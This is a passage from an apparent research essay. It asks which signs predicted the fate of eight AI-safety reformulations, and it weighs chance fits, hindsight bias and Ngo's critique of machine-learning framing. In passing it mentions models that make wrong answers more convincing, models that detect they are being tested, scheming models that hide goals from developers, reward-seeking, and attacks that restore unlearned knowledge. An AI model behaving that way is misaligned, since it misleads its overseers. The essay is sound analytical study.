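A sign can help someone choose a project only if it is readable before the outcome. Checks against the original failure do best here. An outsider could have read this sign five years before the outcome for preference learning, four for TruthfulQA and eight for image robustness, but only in the same year as the outcome for autoencoders and side-effect penalties. Adversarial follow-up fits the outcomes best but is of little use as a forecast. It came nine years early for image robustness but within a year of the outcome in the other seven cases, since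 a successful attack is often how people find out that a method doesn't do what they hoped.

### How little eight cases can prove

Suppose a sign has nothing to do with the outcomes and marks four of the eight cases at random. The number of ways to choose four cases from eight is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

and only one of these picks out exactly the four fruitful ones. A useless sign would therefore fit perfectly 1 time in 70, or 1.4%. The statistician Ronald Fisher used the same arithmetic in 1935 for a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She had eight cups, four of each kind, and only a perfect score would have convinced him.

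A sign with one exception on each side marks three of the four fruitful cases and one of the four drifted ones, which can happen in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. Adding the perfect fit gives 17 of the 70 ways to mark four cases, or 24%. A useless sign would therefore match at least six of the eight outcomes roughly a quarter of the time.

Testing four signs makes it more likely that at least one will fit the outcomes by chance. The probability that at least one fits perfectly is at most 4 in 70, or 5.7%. If the signs were independent of each other, the probability that at least one fits with no more than one exception on each side would be 1 − (53/70)⁴, or 67%. So at least one of the four would probably fit that well even if none of them were related to the outcomes.

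None of the real columns is close to a perfect fit. All four fruitful cases are among the six that had adversarial follow-up, which would happen by chance in 15 of the 70 possible arrangements of outcomes, or 21%. The figure for scale-up is the same, because its pattern requires two particular cases to both be fruitful. For checks against the original failure, the two clear entries would both fit in 20 arrangements, or 29%. These figures understate how easily chance could make a sign look informative, because each sign could have looked necessary, sufficient or both, and each figure covers only the pattern that turned up.

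One judgement can also change the numbers a lot without any new evidence. If image robustness were counted as fruitful because of what it taught researchers, there would be five fruitful cases and three drifted ones. All five would be among the six with adversarial follow-up, which happens by chance in 6 of 56 arrangements, or 11%, down from 21%.

Political scientists have met this problem in qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, points out that the method has no built-in way to estimate how likely its patterns are to arise by chance. He adapted a permutation test, which works like the counts above, and corrected for the number of patterns a researcher tries. He applied it to a study of why some Arab Spring protest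 movements succeeded and found that even very strong results could plausibly have arisen by chance.

More cases would quickly make a coincidental fit less likely. Suppose there were eight fruitful and eight drifted reformulations, and a sign appeared in eight of the sixteen. Of the 12,870 ways to choose those eight, 65, or about 1 in 200, would fit the outcomes with at most one exception on each side. But it would be hard to find sixteen reformulations with enough history to judge.

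Individual cases also provide evidence beyond the table. Charles Ragin, the sociologist who developed qualitative comparative analysis, recommends in slides for NCRM, a British centre for research methods, that researchers combine comparisons across cases with close study of each one, because causes are easiest to see within a single case. In unlearning, for example, Deeb and Roger brought back most of the supposedly removed knowledge, which directly explained why a low score had misled people. Their experiment is better evidence of why attacks on the link matter than the whole column in the table is.

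### Other reasons a sign might fit

The check against the original failure partly overlaps with the verdict it is meant to predict. Dating the entries reduces the overlap, since a check from 2017 can't have been influenced by a verdict from 2022. But the column has only two clear entries, and one of them, the "no" for side-effect penalties, has the same date as the outcome. Excluding it leaves one clear entry.

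Fame could explain why the fruitful cases all had adversarial follow-up. People prefer to attack methods that others care about, and a well-known method attracts funding, staff and follow-up work that might make it fruitful even without the attacks. Sometimes the success clearly came before the attacks. Companies were already selling chatbots trained on human preferences when Wen and Zhong's team showed in 2024 that such training can make wrong answers more convincing. Side-effect penalties had neither attackers nor products, so this case can't show whether attacks would have improved the work.

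Image defences offer a way to separate the two explanations. Hundreds of papers proposed defences against the same threat, and attackers examined only a small share of them. Comparing attacked and unattacked defences that were about equally well known at the start would show which had more influence on later methods. The comparison would hold the original failure, the proxy and much of the funding constant.

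The choice of cases may also limit what such a table can show. Teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of four pupils who arrive at the nurse's office. Coleslaw is the natural suspect because it is the only food all four had eaten, but it would explain nothing if every healthy pupil had eaten it too, and nobody would learn that by questioning only the sick ones. The slides' golden rule is not to choose cases by their outcome. The eight reformulations here differ in outcome, which is better than a list of successes, but all of them are well enough known for people to have written about what went wrong. A proxy that a few researchers improved for a year and then forgot would leave little trace. Such cases could easily be the most common kind of drift, and many of them would also have had no attackers.

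Commercial value is another confound. Preference learning counts as fruitful partly because developers use it, and they would probably use it for commercial reasons alone. The research on over-optimised rewards and misled judges would justify the verdict even without commercial use, but there would have been far less of that research if the method had not been in products. Side-effect penalties were at a commercial disadvantage because they were designed for a different kind of agent from the ones companies went on to sell. Truth probes are the best evidence that commercial success isn't the whole explanation, because they made no money and still changed how researchers test later tools.

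The last problem is that whoever fills in the table already knows how each case turned out. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes how this kind of knowledge biased popular business books. Observers who know that a company is doing well tend to see a clear strategy and a strong culture, and when its profits fall, they describe the same company as complacent. In experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw, people told that their group had done well remembered it as cohesive and open to change, and people told that it had done badly remembered the opposite, although the groups had performed about equally.

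The comparison here resembles *Built to Last*, one of the books Rosenzweig criticises, which paired 18 outstanding companies with 18 that were merely good. Its researchers consulted more than 3,000 documents, but many came from people who knew which companies were succeeding. In the five years after the study, more than half of the 18 outstanding companies failed to match the stock market. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline is normal after exceptional success, but he thinks a decline this large suggests that the book's principles described how people talk about successful companies rather than what made them succeed. He also points out that adding cases averages out noise but not bias. Having sixteen reformulations would make chance a less likely explanation, but a scorer who knew all sixteen outcomes could be wrong in the same direction every time.

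In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew how an event had turned out gave that outcome an average probability of 59%. When asked how likely it would have looked beforehand, the same people gave an average of 49%. The drop was as large as the usual hindsight effect, so people may be able to correct for much of that effect when explicitly asked to. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found more mixed results. After learning an outcome, participants rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before, the reverse of the usual bias, but their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had happened.

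If that pattern is general, records from the time deserve more trust than recollections. Some entries have good records. Gilmer's group published its objections in 2018, Burns's team noted a doubt about its own experiment in a 2022 footnote, and Nanda wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders. The entries for side-effect penalties rely more on what Turner wrote after he had given up on the penalties.

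After the weak-to-strong experiments of 2026, Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical for problems where a computer can grade the outcome. That same year, the news site The Decoder said in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had vanished in production. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who had read only the first would probably fill in the weak-to-strong row differently from someone who had read only the second.

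### Was the recasting itself the mistake?

The four signs all concern what researchers did with a proxy once they had one. Richard Ngo thinks the mistake often came earlier, when safety researchers translated their ideas into the language of machine learning. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, February 2026) argued that the two fields had different ontologies, meaning the basic concepts each uses to describe the world. In classic machine learning, an agent's goal is whatever its reward function specifies, so the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary words produced something like a type error, the error a programmer gets when trying to do arithmetic with a word. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, did not fit either. Both ideas later turned out to describe language models well.

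According to Ngo, translating safety problems into machine-learning terms had serious drawbacks and achieved little. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to safety researchers, partly because the two groups misunderstood each other and partly because some of the objectors were looking for reasons to reject the conclusions. Those who accepted an idea in principle seldom followed it through, since doing so might have changed their career plans. Safety researchers sometimes confused themselves by adapting their concepts to suit the audience.

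His example of such confusion is goal misgeneralisation, the term researchers use when a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is trained on video game levels where it gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. When somebody moves the coin, the agent runs past it to the right. The name implies that there was a correct way to generalise and that the agent missed it. But "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, so the agent can't learn from them which one the designers meant. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalisation" isn't a well-defined concept, and that the machine learning term hides this.

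His other main example is weak-to-strong training. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had come to take situational awareness seriously, which Ngo believes was one of the main reasons he moved into alignment research. But the resulting project left situational awareness out. Ngo thinks the project was unpromising from the start. He says he criticised it inside OpenAI and regrets not doing so clearly in public. He also now places much less value on one of his own best-known papers, which tried to explain alignment in terms of deep learning.

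Ngo is less sure about out-of-context reasoning, a term that Owain Evans and others use for a model's ability to apply facts it learned from training documents when those facts aren't in the prompt. He accepts that framing the idea in machine learning terms seems to have led to interesting experiments. The idea has since proved useful beyond those experiments. The study that trained versions of o3 on invented documents to change what they believed about their grader relied on this ability.

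The table can only partly test Ngo's explanation, because all eight cases are translations into machine learning. A fair test would also need safety ideas that researchers kept in their original terms, and their outcomes. But if translation usually ruins an idea, most of the eight should have gone badly, and the one closest to classic machine learning should have done worst.

Side-effect penalties fit Ngo's claim well, since they lost much of their purpose when people began giving agents instructions in words. The recent trouble with alignment tests also supports it. People normally design benchmarks as if a model answers questions the same way no matter who is asking, so the benchmarks don't account for a model that detects it is being tested.

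Preference learning is the clearest evidence against Ngo. It put the designers' goal into a reward function, as classic machine learning does, and it is the most successful of the eight cases. Ngo might reply that it mattered so much because it helped teach language models to follow instructions, an idea that had no place in classic machine learning. He says in a footnote that training on instructions helped close the gap between the two fields. If so, the translation helped bring in the better concept, roughly as its defenders had hoped.

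His explanation also doesn't account for the differences among the eight cases. Truth probes and unlearning both turned a safety worry into accuracy on a set of questions, but their outcomes differed. The two cases he would find easiest to explain, side-effect penalties and weak-to-strong training, are the only two without a clear "yes" for adversarial follow-up. Eight cases are too few to show whether those two suffered from the wrong concepts or from a lack of adversarial follow-up.

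Leo Gao, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, partly agreed with Ngo in the discussion of *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He remembered that the project was explicitly meant to put alignment into machine learning terms so that more researchers could contribute. He thought it was somewhat predictable that this hadn't worked out, though he hadn't been very confident of that at the time. His account confirms what the project was for. It is weaker evidence that the project's problems were foreseeable, because he was looking back from 2026, as Ngo was when he recalled having been critical.

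The project's record since then is also better than Ngo's description suggests. Anthropic's August follow-up, *Automated alignment researchers (2026)*, scored AI agents by how much of the gap between a baseline and perfect performance on a safety test their methods closed. This score is calculated much like performance gap recovered, but it measures named failures such as deception, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. A conventional kind of score can evidently be applied to a safety concept, although researchers still need to check that the test captures the failure.

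The sharper disagreement was about what researchers should have done instead. Ngo thinks many current safety concepts are as confused as the machine learning concepts of the 2010s. He includes scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers, and complains that people usually treat a model as either a schemer or not. He would rather protect new ideas from premature criticism until they are strong enough to replace the old ones. He points to people outside the large safety organisations who describe language models in terms of personas, the characters a model can play.

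Gao was unconvinced that work on personas had produced anything of value, and said it looked like unfalsifiable "just so stories". Another commenter thought the idea had probably helped guide Evans's research on how training changes a model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen replied that in his experience researchers don't treat scheming as all or nothing, and cited recent work that distinguishes several kinds of reward-seeking. He also objected to delaying experiments until somebody has worked out what "alignment" or "honesty" means.

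Schoen is right that experiments can't wait for perfect definitions, and in several of the eight cases, testing improved the concepts. Nobody had a precise account of what removing knowledge from a model meant until attacks on unlearning made one necessary. Ngo himself grants that machine learning researchers are good at making safety researchers more precise. The persona idea developed similarly. Anthropic's researchers needed Ngo's kind of patience to turn a vague question about the Assistant into a pattern they could measure, and they needed machine learning tools to find out whether they were right.
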